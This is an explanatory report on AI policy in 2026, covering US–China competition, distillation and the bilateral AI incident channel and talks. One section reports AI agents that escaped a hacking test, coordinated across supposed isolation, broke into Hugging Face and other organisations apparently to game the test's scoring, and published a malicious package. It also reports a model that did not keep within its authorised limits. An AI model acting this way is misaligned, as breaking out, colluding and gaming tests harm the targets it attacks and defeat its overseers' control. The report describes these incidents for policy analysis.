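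The clearest reaction came from the US government. Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a think tank, said Mythos was a concrete demonstration that convinced a previously hands-off government that it had to act (Chen and LaMattina, in *How Frontier AI Models Reshape US-China Tech Race*). Officials tried to restrict access to such models. That summer they were still debating how Anthropic should release its next models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*. OpenAI made its own cyber model more capable and more permissive, and Axios reported that it beat Mythos 5 on key benchmarks. OpenAI may well have been planning these changes before April.

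China's response to Mythos is less clear. In early May 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that the American and Chinese governments were considering official talks on AI, led on the American side by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Beijing later that month. China had reason to worry about Mythos, since its networks use much of the same software, but neither government is known to have named the model as a reason for these contacts. The two governments had been planning the summit since 2025, and their officials had already held AI talks in Geneva in May 2024.

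Chinese developers kept releasing strong models that anyone could download. The two best-known models came out within about three months of Anthropic's announcement, so their developers had probably started work before it. These developers did not withhold a model as Anthropic had, though they may not have had one as dangerous.

Withholding Mythos also prevented competitors from copying it through distillation, in which a developer sends large numbers of questions to someone else's model and trains its own model on the answers. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, estimated that American companies were six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones and would be about 18 months ahead without distillation (the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*). With a lead of six to nine months, a Chinese model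 would match Mythos Preview between October 2026 and January 2027. Neaher also expected open models to catch up within about a year, and so wanted the government to put more effort into repairing software than into restricting access.

### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in early summer 2026. Moonshot AI followed with Kimi K3 in July, just before a conference in Shanghai at which Xi promoted China as a leader in AI. Axios reported that GLM-5.2 seemed to match Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at carrying out long tasks on its own. Developers outside China could download both models, so Americans could test the companies' claims themselves.

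Americans disagreed about how close China was to the United States in AI. Stanford University's AI Index suggested that Chinese models had largely closed the gap in quality. Sacks, who had by then left his post as AI czar, put the American lead at six to nine months, and after Kimi K3 he warned that the United States could lose it. Pukar Hamal, who runs SecurityPal AI, thought China still lacked the chips and data to compete at the frontier.

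Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, said Chinese companies might have better models that they had not released. A released model sets only a lower limit on what its developer can do. American intelligence agencies may know more, but outsiders who measure the gap between the two countries by comparing released models could easily underestimate China. They could also underestimate the United States, since American companies hold models back too.

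Anthropic and OpenAI had commercial reasons to emphasise distillation, because they compete with cheap Chinese models and would gain from measures against copying. Outsiders cannot check how far ahead the companies would be without distillation. Sasha Baker, Chhabra's counterpart at OpenAI, put the lead at about six months and acknowledged that Chinese researchers would have very capable models even without distillation.

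Some American concerns were about the products themselves and would remain even if everyone agreed on the size of the American lead. Baker said developers who distilled a model often copied its abilities without its safeguards, so the copies would help with tasks that American companies try to prevent. Cheap open models could also win customers around the world.

The firmest American measures came months later. On 16 November the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Four days later Bessent said American companies had to keep their lead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The timing is consistent with a delayed reaction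 to the summer's models. But Nvidia's chief executive had just resigned amid spying allegations, and scrutiny of alleged chip smuggling was growing, either of which could also explain the timing.

### AI agents that broke into real organisations

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, revealed that someone had broken into its systems. Four days later, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found that the attackers were probably its own AI agents, models that carry out tasks with little supervision. The agents had escaped from a test of their hacking ability.

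According to the first accounts, the agents had been trying to steal information that would help them cheat on the test. METR later investigated and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored.

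On 30 July, ten days after OpenAI identified its agents, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that these tests dated back to April. Mythos 5 had also published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident.

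OpenAI's report probably prompted Anthropic's. Anthropic had said nothing publicly about tests that began in April until OpenAI admitted something similar. It may have known earlier and decided that silence had become too risky, or it may have discovered the break-ins only when OpenAI's report led it to check its records. Pressure from regulators may instead have prompted the disclosure. Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission had begun an inquiry before OpenAI spoke.

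The effect does not seem to have spread to Meta and Google. In September Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said the company had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, but a delay is much less embarrassing to admit than a break-in. Neither Meta nor Google is known to have published a report like OpenAI's or Anthropic's. They may have had no such incident, or they may have chosen not to disclose one. Google has been more open about distillation, of which it is a victim. Baker said Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all published assessments of distillation on their own platforms.

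Both companies that reported break-ins also slowed some of their work. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training, and Anthropic stopped external cyber tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks. They seem to have been responding to evidence that their own models were dangerous, not to a competitor's success.

### The call to slow down

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic promised to admit evaluators regardless of what its competitors did.

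Altman agreed that the industry needed to slow down and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026). Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Three days after the essay, Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and cited Meta's delay of Muse as an example of a company acting responsibly on its own (ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). On 29 September Google, Meta and four other companies signed a voluntary White House accord that covered internal controls and outside auditors but did not commit them to slow down.

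Companies can let in an evaluator more easily than they can give up a release. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay, and Google announced a new model on 30 September, although it restricted initial access. OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October, but it had its own reason to do so. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), the model had not reliably kept within its authorised limits.

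In January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, paid for a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America must win the AI war. By November 2026, he was Meta's chief AI officer and his public emphasis had changed considerably. He published an essay warning that people might lose control of AI systems far more intelligent than themselves (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). He called for researchers to take a different path, but the essay did not commit Meta to stopping or delaying any work.

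### The US–China dialogue

The US and Chinese governments held their first AI exchange of 2026 in the United States around 20 September, a few days before Xi met Trump in Washington. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led it during a round of trade negotiations. *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (Securities Times, 2026) reports that on 24 September a Chinese Commerce Ministry spokesman called it the first dialogue on AI under the trade-consultation mechanism. *US, Chinese officials talk trade, AI ahead of Xi visit* (Mueller, 2026) quotes Bessent as saying that officials had picked up where they "left off in Beijing". If that applies to the AI part of the agenda, the work began in May, before anyone had disclosed the July break-ins.

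The White House announced the result on 25 September, and China published its version the next day. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which differ mainly in wording.

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Super Intelligence Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
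| Other result | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for "AI incidents" |

"SI" stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The White House said he and Xi had agreed to use the term (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)), but the Chinese text still used "AI". Neither text defined an "incident". Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder, asked whether the word would cover a stolen model, an AI-assisted break-in or a market crash, and who would answer at each end of the channel (The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*).

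Neither government's description of the dialogue names OpenAI, Hugging Face or a particular break-in. The closest thing to an official link is a Sing Tao Daily report on Bessent's plans, *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026), which lists runaway agents among the main risks the two sides hoped to agree on. Journalists and researchers drew the link more directly. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, thought a hotline could help if AI agents entered sensitive American or Chinese systems, because it was unclear how either government would otherwise show that it had not ordered an attack.

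Chinese state media came close to making the same connection. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, described what negotiators might discuss in November. They would first need to agree on a definition of serious risk, then decide which cases of models escaping control to report, how quickly, and what should happen if a government failed to report one. The article also called for more countries to have a say. Compulsory reporting would go well beyond the September agreement, and the article is not an official statement of China's position.

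At a dinner in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. Phoenix TV's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) reports that Xie Feng, the Chinese ambassador, spoke at the same dinner about stable relations and wider cooperation, but does not report that he mentioned AI accidents. The difference could reflect what each man wanted to emphasise that evening, but it fits a pattern of American officials giving more public detail about the AI talks than Chinese officials did.

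Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed people must always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should start without a person involved. VOA found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. According to the Chinese news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. This is compatible with Bessent's account but does not mention military decisions.

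Even on Bessent's account, this was partly a return to an earlier position. In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent described a broader commitment, covering all major military operations, but the earlier agreement shows that the two countries could agree on human control without the revelations of 2026.

It is unclear whether the separate exchange due by November took place. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both sides had confirmed a meeting for 27 November. On 24 November, Abiri (2026) wrote about the next round as still to come in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an opinion article in the Chinese outlet Caixin. By early December, neither government was known to have announced that the meeting had taken place. The White House could count the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as the promised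 exchange, but United Daily News described the 27 November meeting as separate.

### Did disclosure open talks or sharpen the race?

The main evidence that disclosure made talks possible is what the two governments chose to discuss. After OpenAI and Anthropic reported agents breaking into other organisations, American and Chinese officials agreed on a channel for AI incidents, and runaway agents were reportedly on the agenda. Rivals can also discuss accidents without either having to accept a limit on what its models can do. But officials were considering talks by early May, so the timing fits Mythos at least as well as the July break-ins. Trump also wanted trade agreements from his meetings with Xi, and AI may have been an easy addition to the agenda.

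Officials' actions during the talks lend some support to the other reading. Washington tightened chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting. On 1 December the Chinese Commerce Ministry accused the United States of trying to suppress China's AI development by limiting access to overseas computing power. It also protested against American sanctions on a Chinese AI start-up and its investors over alleged theft of trade secrets (United Daily News' *美政府示警大陸投資風險 陸商務部批：惡意干涉中國內政*). These measures concern competition more than accidents, but they do not show that disclosure caused the competition, because American chip controls on China date from 2022.

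Some American analysts wanted this response. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that China would sign limits on AI to slow the United States, then break them. They think inspectors could not verify such limits, since the same model can write a legal brief and a fraudulent email. They recommend that Washington move as fast as possible and restrict its rivals' access to chips. Their objection is much weaker against a hotline, because a government can use one to report an accident without proving how capable its models are.

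Transformer's article questions whether there was a single AI race that disclosure could intensify. China's main plan for using AI in the economy does not mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most tasks, and the state has not gathered its computing power into one national project. The article argues that American companies exaggerated the race partly to win contracts and avoid regulation. It also describes a Chinese participant at a 2025 conference in Shanghai who said it had become harder to argue for safety rules in China because of Trump's AI Action Plan, which opens by saying the United States is in a race for global dominance. By that account, a declaration of rivalry did the harm without any new information about American models.

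The two readings may each be right about different disclosures. Many Americans used the capabilities shown by R1, Mythos and the Chinese models to argue for staying ahead. After the break-ins showed what could go wrong, companies responded with pauses and promises of outside checks. This division is only approximate, since Mythos also led Washington to consider tighter safeguards, and four episodes are too few to establish a pattern.

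Chinese-language records from late July and August 2026 would be the best evidence of whether the disclosures influenced the talks. If disclosure of the break-ins did influence Beijing, the records should show ministries warning Chinese developers about similar accidents, or officials proposing incident reporting to Washington, before the September negotiations. Statements written for Chinese officials would be more useful than speeches for foreign visitors. If the records showed that the agenda was already settled in May, the July disclosures could not have led to the talks, though they might have added runaway agents as a topic. A decision by Beijing to stop companies from openly releasing their most capable models would also be informative. Chhabra expects the Communist Party to worry eventually about the hacking abilities it allows companies to release to the public.

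Spending decisions could be evidence of a race if researchers know when companies and governments made them. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026) reports that the four companies planned to spend 77% more than in the previous year. They had set these totals by the time they finished reporting first-quarter results, before the July break-ins, and Amazon and Alphabet raised theirs further in July. Growing customer demand could explain both the original plans and the increases. A clearer sign of a race would be a budget raised above an earlier plan soon after a disclosure, with internal papers showing that the rival's progress was the reason.

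What the money bought would also matter. A government frightened by Mythos might spend on repairing its software, while one that wanted to catch up would buy chips and build data centres. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies were ordering few H200 chips because China was trying to build its own. China's programme could therefore speed up even while orders for American chips stayed low, and only figures for domestic chip production and data centres would show whether it had done so after the revelations.
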